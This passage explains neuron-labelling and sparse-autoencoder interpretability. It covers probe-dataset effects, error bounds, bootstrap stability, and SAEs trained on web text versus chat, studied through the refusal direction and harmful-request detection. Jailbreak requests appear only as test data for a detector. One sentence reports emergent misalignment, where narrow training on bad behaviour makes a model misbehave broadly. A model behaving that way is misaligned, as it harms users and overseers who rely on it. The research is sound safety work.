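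| Patch added | Average activation in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| Random patch | 0.16 |
| Patch that most activates the channel | 0.25 |
| Patch that least activates the channel | 0.03 |

The least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels. Some drop was expected, because Hesse and colleagues chose these patches for their low activations. But the patches also suppressed the channel when pasted into other images, which suggests that the effect is not limited to the images they came from. The definition is broad enough, however, that a channel can meet it even if the suppression has little effect on the network's output.

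Labels that contain "not", like some of La Rosa and Gilpin's, don't solve the problem, because they mean that the neuron's active regions and the concept rarely overlap in the probe images. This can happen even if the concept has no effect on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that an earlier method had labelled with "not", the neurons' activation fell no more than it did with random patches.

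Missing these effects can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin cancer classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. They then used a standard correction that discourages the network from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch appeared beside them, apparently because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%. A researcher who looked only at the training images of malignant lesions could not have discovered that patches mattered, because none of those images contained one.

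Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the least-activating inputs as well as the most-activating ones. CLIP-Dissect could name a heron neuron without any pictures of herons, but the probe dataset must include Leonbergers, or something very similar, for the least-activating images to show that Leonbergers suppress a neuron.

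## How much a neuron's label changes when the probe dataset is redrawn

Drawing a different 50,000 photographs from the same source might change some neurons' labels by chance. Yan and colleagues, whose formula for labeling a neuron includes the probe dataset, worked out how large this effect can be and proposed a way to measure it.

### Naming a neuron as the reverse of learning

To name a neuron, a researcher searches for a concept that fits the fixed neuron on a probe dataset. This search can overfit, just as supervised learning can when it searches for a network that fits fixed labels on a training set. Among 1,000 candidate concepts, some will by chance match the neuron better on this sample than on other images, and choosing the highest score favours those concepts.

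Let sim(f, c) be the similarity between neuron f and concept c over the whole distribution that the images come from, and let ŝim(f, c) be the similarity measured on the probe dataset. For a single concept, statistical theory provides an error bound r(δ), which the difference between the two exceeds with a probability of at most δ. To cover every concept in a finite list C, Yan and colleagues allow each one a failure probability of δ/|C|, where |C| is the number of concepts. These probabilities add up to δ, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

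|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every c in C.

At worst, the chosen concept ĉ scored too high by r and the truly best concept c* scored too low by r. Since ĉ still won on the sample,

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ/|C|).

The result guarantees only that ĉ is nearly as good as the best concept by the chosen measure. It assumes that the images are drawn independently from the distribution the researcher cares about.

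### Error bounds for three measures of similarity

The size of r depends on the measure. In the table, n is the number of probe images and ρ is the concept's base rate. For IoU, m is the number of images on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both.

| Measure | Meaning | Error bound r(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent | √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) |
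| AUC | Chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it | √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) |
| IoU | Images with both, divided by images with at least one | √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) |

Suppose a researcher has 50,000 images and 1,000 candidate concepts and wants 95% confidence. Then δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000, and the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6. The error bounds are

accuracy: √(10.6 / 100,000) ≈ 0.01

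AUC at a base rate of 10%: 0.0103 / √(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

AUC at a base rate of 0.1%: 0.0103 / √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.33.

The chosen concept's AUC is guaranteed only to be within twice these amounts of the best concept's AUC. If the competing concepts all have a base rate of 0.1%, the gap could be as large as 0.65. This guarantee is useless because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is at most 0.5 below the best possible AUC.

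The AUC bound comes from *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues. AUC compares every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, and replacing one of them can change the AUC by as much as 1/50. Replacing one of the others can change it by at most 1/49,950, so the 50 images account for almost all of the uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues show that estimating AUC with the same precision as accuracy requires 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)) times as many images, where ρ is the base rate. That is about 11 times as many at a base rate of 10% and 1,000 times at 0.1%, or 50 million images in this example.

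A longer list of concepts has a much smaller effect. Going from 1,000 candidate concepts to 20,000 raises all three bounds by only 13%, because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm. Halving the bounds takes four times as many images.

These are worst-case figures, and real errors are often smaller. Yan and colleagues simulated neurons with 1,000 candidate concepts each and found that the errors shrank at about the predicted rate as the sample grew. They also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with between 100 and 50,000 ImageNet images. One neuron's labels were "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's were "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they show only a few examples. Their theory has no formula for CLIP-Dissect's score, so the bounds in the table don't apply to it directly.

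### Why a tight bound on accuracy helps little with rare concepts

Accuracy has the smallest error bound, but it barely distinguishes one rare concept from another. If a neuron is active on exactly the 50 images that show a heron in a probe dataset of 50,000, the label "heron" has an accuracy of 100%. A concept that appears in none of the images has an accuracy of 99.9%, because it disagrees with the neuron on only 50 of them. A concept that appears in 50 other images still has an accuracy of 99.8%.

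The right label's accuracy is therefore 0.001 or 0.002 higher than the next best label's, while the guarantee allows an error of 0.02. Reducing that error to 0.002 would take about 5 million images. Accuracy is easy to estimate here because nearly all of it comes from images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, but those images are little help in identifying the right label.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested for this weakness. They took neurons with known or well-matched concepts and randomly deleted half of each concept's positive labels, which should lower a useful score. In a second test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones. They required a drop of at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons:

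| Measure | Score drops when half the labels are missing | Score drops when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% of neurons | 70.4% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy failed both tests and AUC failed the first. (AUC here means the version in the table of error bounds, which uses the neuron's activation to predict the concept.) IoU passed both, but its error bound can be too large for rare concepts. If a neuron counts as active on 2,500 of the 50,000 images (5%) and a concept appears in only 50 of the 50,000, the error bound is about 0.046, more than twice the highest possible IoU of 0.02 (50/2,500).

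Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another measure when AUC is unreliable for rare concepts. The error bound alone is a poor guide to choosing one, because a measure is useful only if it scores the right concept above the others by more than its likely error. Of the measures Oikarinen and colleagues tested, correlation was best at identifying neurons' correct concepts. There is no simple formula for its error, but in simulations by Yan and colleagues that error also fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

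### Resampling the images and counting votes

A researcher can also measure stability directly. The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one at hand. Yan and colleagues apply it to neuron labels as follows:

1. Draw n images at random from the n probe images, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
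2. Run the naming method on this resample and record the neuron's label.
3. Repeat this K times and count the votes for each label.
4. Starting with the most common label, add labels to a set until they account for at least a chosen number of votes, such as 95 out of 100.

Suppose "horse" gets 70 votes, "cow" 20, "dog" 8 and "sheep" 2. The first two labels total only 90 votes, so the researcher adds "dog" to the set, which brings the total to 98. The researcher reports that the neuron's concept is probably horse, cow or dog.

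The paper's main text and appendix give different formulas for the probability that this set includes the right concept, but the reasoning behind them is simple. If the right concept is "sheep", all 98 votes for the set were errors, so the set can miss the right concept only if at least 98 of the 100 resamples gave the wrong label. If each resample independently had a 10% chance of error, that would practically never happen. At that error rate, the main text's formula guarantees only a 0.03% chance that the set includes the right concept. The appendix's formula swaps the probabilities of a right and a wrong label, so its guarantee gets weaker as the method gets more reliable.

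Independence is a strong assumption, however, because all the resamples come from the same images. If those images happen to produce the wrong label, most of the resamples will too. A weaker guarantee holds without independence. If each resample has probability p of producing the wrong label, the expected number of errors in 100 resamples is 100p, so the chance of 95 or more errors is at most 100p/95, or about 1.05p. In the worst case, then, the set is no more likely to include the right concept than a single resample is to produce it. The set is mainly useful for showing which other labels the method nearly chose.

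The theory also requires the right concept to be on the list and to beat every other concept by some margin Δ. For accuracy, the bound on a fresh sample's chance of error is

p = 2|C| · e^(−nΔ²/2).

With 50,000 images and 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.03 makes p less than one in a million, and one of 0.02 makes it about 9%. With the heron neuron's margin of 0.002, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee. A list of 20,000 English words makes large margins unlikely, since many words have close synonyms.

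### How stable the labels were

Yan and colleagues applied this procedure to Network Dissection, which needs outlined concepts, and to CLIP-Dissect, which needs only a word list. They labeled the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 100 resamples. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and tended to be concrete. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89.

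The appendix compares the methods on two more image networks, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base. The table gives the average share of votes for a neuron's most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of its votes.

| Network | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90%, Network Dissection | Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect |
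|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image. That can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base. The vocabulary may also matter. If a neuron's votes are divided between "bird" and "birding", its label looks unstable even though its meaning has hardly changed.

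A stable label can be wrong. A method that labeled every neuron "object" would get 100 votes out of 100 each time. Network Dissection gave hidden neurons more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect in this comparison, but it was less accurate on ResNet-50 neurons with known names.

The procedure takes fairly little compute, because the network and CLIP process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with a list of 1,198 concepts. With 20,000 words, the resampling took longer than processing the images.

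### Sampling error and distribution mismatch

The bootstrap estimates how much a label depends on the luck of the draw from one source. It can't show whether that source resembles the data on which the network was trained or will be used. Let P be the distribution that the probe images come from and Q the distribution that the researcher wants to know about. The total error then has two parts:

|ŝim − sim over Q| ≤ |ŝim − sim over P| + |sim over P − sim over Q|

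The first part is sampling error, which r bounds and which shrinks as the number of images grows. The second is distribution mismatch, which more images from P won't reduce. Yan and colleagues in effect assume this mismatch is zero when they require the probe images to come from the true distribution.

In tests of CLIP-Dissect, the ImageNet validation set led to about twice as many correct names as CIFAR-100. The two sets are equally large, so a bound based on the number of images is the same for both and doesn't account for this difference.

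Resampling also can't add a concept that the probe dataset lacks. If no image shows a heron, no resample will either, and Network Dissection might give a heron-detecting neuron the same wrong label all 100 times. The label can then look more secure than it would if the dataset had a few heron images. With three, for example, about 5% of resamples would contain none of them, and the researcher might see the label change and realize how little evidence supports it.

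Few studies measure both kinds of error on the same network. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did so with a labelled method in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They looked for neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B that predict whether the model will answer a question incorrectly. A classifier with a penalty on its weights selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons for each of three question sets. The researchers then measured the overlap between selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either.

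Across five resamples of the same question set, the average overlap between selections was 0.45 to 0.69. Between different question sets, it was 0.29, 0.08 and 0. Differences in selection size limit these overlaps to at most 0.4 to 0.8, but the observed values are far lower. Changing the question set therefore altered the selection more than resampling it did. However, the selections are very small, and the penalty tends to choose arbitrarily among neurons that behave alike. Cavus and colleagues found that a classifier trained on general trivia also worked well on biomedical questions, so different neurons can carry much of the same information.

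Sampling error can be just as serious when a method uses only a few examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) studied descriptions of SAE latents in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored how well each description predicted its latent's activations, then repeated the scoring with new random examples from one text collection and with examples from four collections. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean that each latent gets the same score every time.

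For the most stable of their four scoring methods, the share was 0.18 across redraws and 0.15 across collections in Pythia-160M. In Apertus-8B it was 0.07 across redraws and 0.41 across collections. New examples from the same collection were therefore enough to make the scores unreliable. van der Ben and colleagues caution that disagreement between redraws is noise, while a latent that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may really be specific to one kind of text. But scores also disagreed between two similar collections of general web text, which suggests that noise causes some of the variation between collections too.

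Reporting where the inputs came from along with the margin of error would make the distinction clearer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes this for experiments that change a network's activations. The researcher defines the result as an average over a stated distribution of inputs, and the confidence interval applies to that distribution.

For neuron labels, a researcher could run the bootstrap separately on each source. If nearly all resamples of ADE20k labeled a neuron "pool table" and nearly all resamples of Pascal labeled it "horse", sampling chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Without this check, researchers can't easily tell how much of a disagreement comes from the change of source. The figures for Network Dissection on ResNet-50 imply that two resamples of the same images would give a neuron different labels between 21% and 37% of the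 time. Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for about half of their neurons when they switched from ADE20k to Pascal. Their neurons came from another network and had all passed a minimum score on both datasets, so they may have been more stable than average. Even so, some of those labels could have changed with a new sample from ADE20k.

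## Sparse autoencoders trained on web text and on chat

Changing the probe images can change a neuron's label, but it doesn't change the neuron. An SAE learns its directions from the probe dataset, so different data can change the directions as well as their labels. In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, one with web text and one with chat. They checked how well each SAE captured the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which they already knew to be important.

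### Two SAEs for one layer

The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model with about half a billion parameters. A chat model is a base model, trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, that has been trained further on conversations. Kissane and colleagues took activations from the middle of the model's 24 layers. They trained one SAE on activations from the Pile ("web text" for short) and the other on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various language models. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical.

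Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with special markers where each message begins and ends. The researchers put the web text into this format too, as if each passage were a user's message. The training data for both SAEs therefore included the markers, and the main difference was the text between the markers.

They first tested each SAE on both kinds of text. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss increases when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

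| SAE's training data | Test data | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat | 75.4% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web text | 74.2% | 71 | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 63 | 0.280 |

On chat, the web-text SAE left about 30% more of the variance unexplained than the chat SAE, even though it used more latents per token. On web text, the chat SAE did worse on all three measures. The figures are averages over only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each, without margins of error, but the pattern is consistent.

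Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on. A researcher who ran only this test would have thought them equally good and missed that one was worse at representing conversations.

### The refusal direction as a yardstick

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE has found any particular concept. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs that recovered few of the known concepts reconstructed the activations as well as one that recovered many. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in a 2025 Google DeepMind report that nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model. This makes it hard to say what an SAE should have found.

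Kissane and colleagues dealt with this by choosing one direction that they could measure without an SAE:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They used 64 pairs of requests and took the activations at the last position, just before the model starts its answer. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that this direction, r, largely controls whether chat models refuse. If an SAE is good at finding the concepts a model uses, it should reconstruct r from a few latents with clear meanings. The check uses labels for the requests, but the SAEs are trained without them.

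If we average an SAE's reconstructions over the harmful requests and subtract the average over the harmless ones, the constant term cancels and we get

r̂ = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + m₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and mᵢ is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The relative error of the reconstruction is

‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

The chat SAE had a lower relative error than the web-text SAE, and its r̂ also had a higher cosine similarity with r.

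The researchers then tested how many latents each SAE needed. They kept only the k latents with the largest absolute values of m and chose new multipliers for them to minimize the error. With a single latent, the lowest possible relative error is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the latent's direction and r. For example, a latent whose cosine with r is 0.6 would leave an error of 0.64. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the chat SAE reached with one.

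This may overstate the difference somewhat, since the 32 latents with the largest m aren't necessarily the best set of 32. A bigger concern is that r, like other differences of averages, may combine several concepts. Smith and colleagues found that some of the harmless requests in their own data were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A direction computed from those requests would partly represent question marks. An SAE with separate latents for harm and for question marks would need both to rebuild that direction, which wouldn't really be a defect.

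It therefore matters what the latents represent as well as how many an SAE needs.

### What the top latents seem to represent

Kissane and colleagues examined the three latents with the largest values of m in each SAE, using top-activating inputs from about 4 million tokens of chat:

| SAE | m | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Markers at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
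| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | Markers at the end of a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | Markers, often at the end of the model's answer |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks and sometimes markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Markers at the end of a harmless request |

The chat SAE's latents divide requests into harmful and harmless, much as r does. The web-text SAE also has a latent for harmless requests, but its other two have no clear connection to refusal. The researchers describe these interpretations as shallow. They examined the web-text latents only on chat, and the BERT study suggests that the same latents might seem to mean something different on web text.

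The web-text SAE did have another latent that seemed to respond to harm in general. It was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in a message. The researchers suspect that the Pile has plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests, and that an SAE with about 32,000 latents is too small to learn a latent for something so rare.

It may also matter that r comes from the markers that end a message. Passages of web text are usually much longer than chat messages, so these markers were probably rarer in the web-text data, and the web-text SAE may have devoted fewer latents to them. The model's answers seem to matter less. An SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, rebuilt r better than the web-text SAE did with four times as much data.

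An intervention on the model also favoured the chat SAE, whose closest latent to r had more influence on refusal than the web-text SAE's.

### Chat data and the chat model

Kissane and colleagues also tested whether an SAE can learn about refusal from a model that has not learned to refuse. They trained two more SAEs on activations from the base model, before its chat training, using the same two datasets. That gave four SAEs, one for each combination of model and data. They judged all four against the same refusal direction, taken from the chat model.

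The SAE trained on chat data with the base model reconstructed the direction r better than the SAE trained on web text with the chat model, and its closest latent was closer to r. The choice of data therefore mattered more than the choice of model in this test, though chat training may still change the activations. Apparently the base model's activations already vary along something like r when it processes harmful and harmless requests, and chat data make this variation common enough for an SAE to learn.

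The study covers only one small model, one SAE for each combination of model and data, one type of SAE and one direction. Repeating it with several random starting points would help, since Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *FaithfulSAE*, for one model, that two SAEs trained on the same data can share fewer than one latent in ten. Some support does come from a larger model, Llama-3-8B, for which Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, of several combinations of datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective latents for chat applications.

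A much larger SAE might reduce the need for chat data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as in the Qwen study. It was trained on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. The researchers then applied it to conversations with further-trained versions of the model to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The SAE was evidently useful on chat, but we can't tell what it missed without a chat-trained SAE of the same size to compare it with.

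### Detecting harmful requests in a larger model

Smith and colleagues tested whether chat data would make SAEs good enough for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model from Google. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test differed from those in the training requests.

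Google DeepMind had trained its existing SAEs for this model much as Kissane and colleagues trained their web-text SAE. The activations came from the chat model, but the inputs were pretraining text formatted as users' messages. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned these SAEs on conversations, including the model's own answers, and also trained new SAEs on chat alone.

A linear classifier that used the whole activation vector reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the new requests. The best single latents from the original SAEs did much worse. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat closed about half of the gap. Training them from scratch was no better, so the researchers recommend fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Combining several latents helped, but detectors that used about 20 latents and fitted the training requests well were still clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new ones.

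Some of the missing information is lost in the reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained the linear classifier on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on the new requests fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on chat data thus removed only about a fifth of the loss. On requests similar to those in training, both SAEs lowered the score by less than 0.003, so the problem would have been easy to miss in a test on those requests alone.

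Distribution mismatch therefore seems to explain part of the SAEs' poor performance, but probably not all of it. Even adding the requests from the detection task to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, although Smith and colleagues caution that their results may be noisy. They suggest the remaining gap may arise because the SAEs failed to isolate harmful intent, or because the model does not represent it as a single concept, in which case the linear classifier succeeds by combining many concepts.

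Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objects that the test is weak evidence about the quality of the SAEs. Even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give better detectors on new data, because a detector that uses only a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. This objection applies less to the comparison between the original and fine-tuned SAEs, since both were tested on the same task. That comparison shows that chat data helped, whatever the reason for the remaining gap.

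### Latents on unfamiliar inputs

An SAE's training loss does not directly constrain what its latents do outside the training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* notes that a latent can detect only part of a concept that was missing from the training data. For example, a latent might respond to some pictures of an unfamiliar animal and miss others. A latent that correctly stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs may also miss many familiar inputs it should detect.

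*SAeUron* (2025) measured the effect of leaving concepts out of an SAE's training data. The researchers trained the SAE on an image generator's activations for 25 of 50 artistic styles, then used its latents to stop the generator from producing a chosen style. This worked 99.8% of the time for styles in the training data and 51.0% for the others. They take the second figure as evidence that SAEs can generalise to new concepts. However, the generator's accuracy on the styles it was supposed to keep also fell, from 99.2% to 67.4%, so part of the apparent success may come from damage to the generator's ability to produce styles in general.

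The data used to choose latents from a trained SAE can cause similar problems. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. Of the latents chosen on one dataset of questions, several did well on a set of equations, but only a few did well on two other datasets. Switching to a different dataset for the same task changed which latents were chosen and sometimes gave much worse results. The study concludes that the usual way of choosing latents can fail even when the SAE contains good ones.

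In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues examined what latents seem to represent on unfamiliar images. They trained SAEs on several layers of an ImageNet classifier, and GPT-5.5 named each latent from the training images that activated it most. They then took 200 ordinary ImageNet images, 200 images of things outside ImageNet's classes, and 200 images altered by, for example, visual corruption or a change of style. For each image and layer, GPT-5.5 judged whether the names of the three most active latents fitted the image.

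The names fitted less often on both kinds of unfamiliar image, and the gap was larger in later layers. One possible reason is that these SAEs have to keep a fixed number of latents active, either 128 or 384 out of 2,048, even when an image contains nothing they have learned to represent.

The names could also be the problem, because they were based only on familiar images. A latent might respond to a real property of an unfamiliar image that isn't in its name. For instance, a latent named "white and brown dogs" might be active on a cow with the same colouring, and the judge would mark the name as wrong even if the latent had detected the colours correctly. Renaming the latents using a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images would help separate these explanations. Karmacharya and colleagues also note that a mismatch in a later layer may have begun in an earlier one.

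Their method can help detect when an SAE is being used on unfamiliar inputs. For each image, they compute the cosine similarity between the latents' activations and the average activations for the class that the network predicts, then average the similarities over the layers. Low similarity suggests that the image is unlike the training data. On eight collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes, this score distinguished unfamiliar from familiar images with an average AUC of 92.4% for one network and 89.6% for another. It was much less reliable when the unfamiliar images were similar to ImageNet's, with AUCs of 72.6% and 64.3% on the hardest collection.

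### What current open collections use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers download existing ones. The choice of training data then passes to everyone who uses them. Three recent collections made different choices:

| Collection | Models | Training data for the SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, base and chat versions | Pretraining text, then chat for the chat versions |
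| Qwen-Scope | Six base models and one chat model from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | Pretraining text for all seven |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Three Qwen3 chat models | FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages |

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Its SAEs for chat models start as copies of the SAEs for the corresponding base models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then fine-tune them on the chat models' own answers to prompts from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. This follows the recommendation of Smith and colleagues and goes further than the Qwen1.5 experiment, where the answers came from various other models. Both collections of prompts date from 2023 and consist of conversations, so these SAEs may still be poorly suited to other uses of a chat model, such as long programming tasks.

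The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used the company's own pretraining data throughout, even for its one chat model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose chat models because these are closer to what people use, but trained their SAEs on FineWeb-Edu. This pairing of a chat model with web text is the one that did worse at rebuilding the refusal direction than a base model with chat data.

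You can't tell from the usual quality scores whether this matters. He and colleagues measured reconstruction on other text from FineWeb-Edu, and McDougall and colleagues ran most of their tests on pretraining text. In the Qwen1.5 experiment, the web-text SAE also looked as good as the chat SAE when tested on its own kind of data. Anyone who plans to study conversations with a downloaded SAE can easily check for this problem by measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on conversations.

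He and colleagues did find a latent connected with refusal in their web-trained SAEs. They looked for latents that were active while the model produced a refusal beginning "I'm sorry", then added the chosen latent's direction to the model's activations. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the refusal rate on one set of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, and the rate on safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The score counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so the latent may represent apologetic wording, which is common on the web, more than recognition of a harmful request. Checking whether the latent is active at the end of harmful requests, before the model has written anything, would help distinguish the two.

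## Rare concepts and the size of the dataset

An SAE with too few latents to represent every concept tends to cover the frequent ones first. Harmful requests are rare in web text, which may be why the web-text SAE in the Qwen1.5 experiment captured the refusal direction poorly. A researcher who wants a latent for a rare concept can enlarge the dictionary, change the data or change the loss.

### Frequency times squared strength

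For a rare concept, a latent can lower an SAE's average squared error by about pa², the base rate times the square of the strength, so pa² is roughly what the latent is worth. (This ignores the sparsity term, which takes proportionately more from weak concepts.)

Suppose a chat model represents "text about harm" with a strength of 1 and "request about to be refused" with a strength of 3. With made-up but plausible base rates, the two latents are worth the following:

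| Probe dataset | Base rate of text about harm | Value of its latent | Base rate of refused requests | Value of its latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.001 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 × 9 = 0.00009 |
| Chat | 0.002 | 0.002 × 1 = 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 |

An SAE with room for only one of these concepts would represent text about harm if it were trained on web text. If it were trained on chat, it would represent refused requests instead.

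The two latents would be equally valuable in web text if the base rate of refused requests rose about elevenfold, to 0.00011. A million tokens of web text contain 10 occurrences of the concept, so the researcher would need to add about 100. If each one comes at the end of a 50-token request, the added text is only 5,000 tokens, or half a percent of the total.

A common concept can also take up several latents before a rare one gets any. Suppose half of the text about harm concerns poison, which has its own direction and a strength of 0.5. In web text, a latent for poison is worth 0.0005 × 0.25 = 0.000125, which is more than the 0.00009 for refused requests. An SAE with room for two latents would represent harm and poison but not refused requests.

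### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency affects whether SAEs find it in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs of three sizes on the model's middle layer and looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a short text ending in its name and took the five most active latents on the last token. A language model described these latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

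Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those that it mentioned rarely or never did not. For all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use:

| Latents in the SAE | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Latents in use | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
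| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion latents in use to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

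The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so Templeton and colleagues can't tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAEs' data or in the model's. The model may represent rare concepts only weakly because it has seen so little of them. But the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that the SAE's data probably matter independently. An SAE may also keep the information about a concept without having a latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

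The rule doesn't account for how strongly a concept affects the activations, and a strong effect might allow some rarer concepts to get a latent. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. One latent tracked tropical cyclones, which were present at only about one in 10,000 of the model's grid points. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cyclone points it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Cyclones probably affect the activations strongly, which may be why they got a latent. However, they are only about 2.4 times rarer than one in 4,096, so they could also have got one without an unusually strong effect, despite somewhat unfavourable odds.

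### Larger dictionaries and added text

Enlarging the dictionary takes a lot of compute, because the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the number of tokens must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million latents in use to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

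Many of the extra latents also represent finer versions of concepts that a smaller SAE already had. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some of the added latents had no counterpart in the smallest SAE, such as a group about earthquakes. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also found that some latents in larger SAEs resemble those in smaller ones, while others are entirely new.

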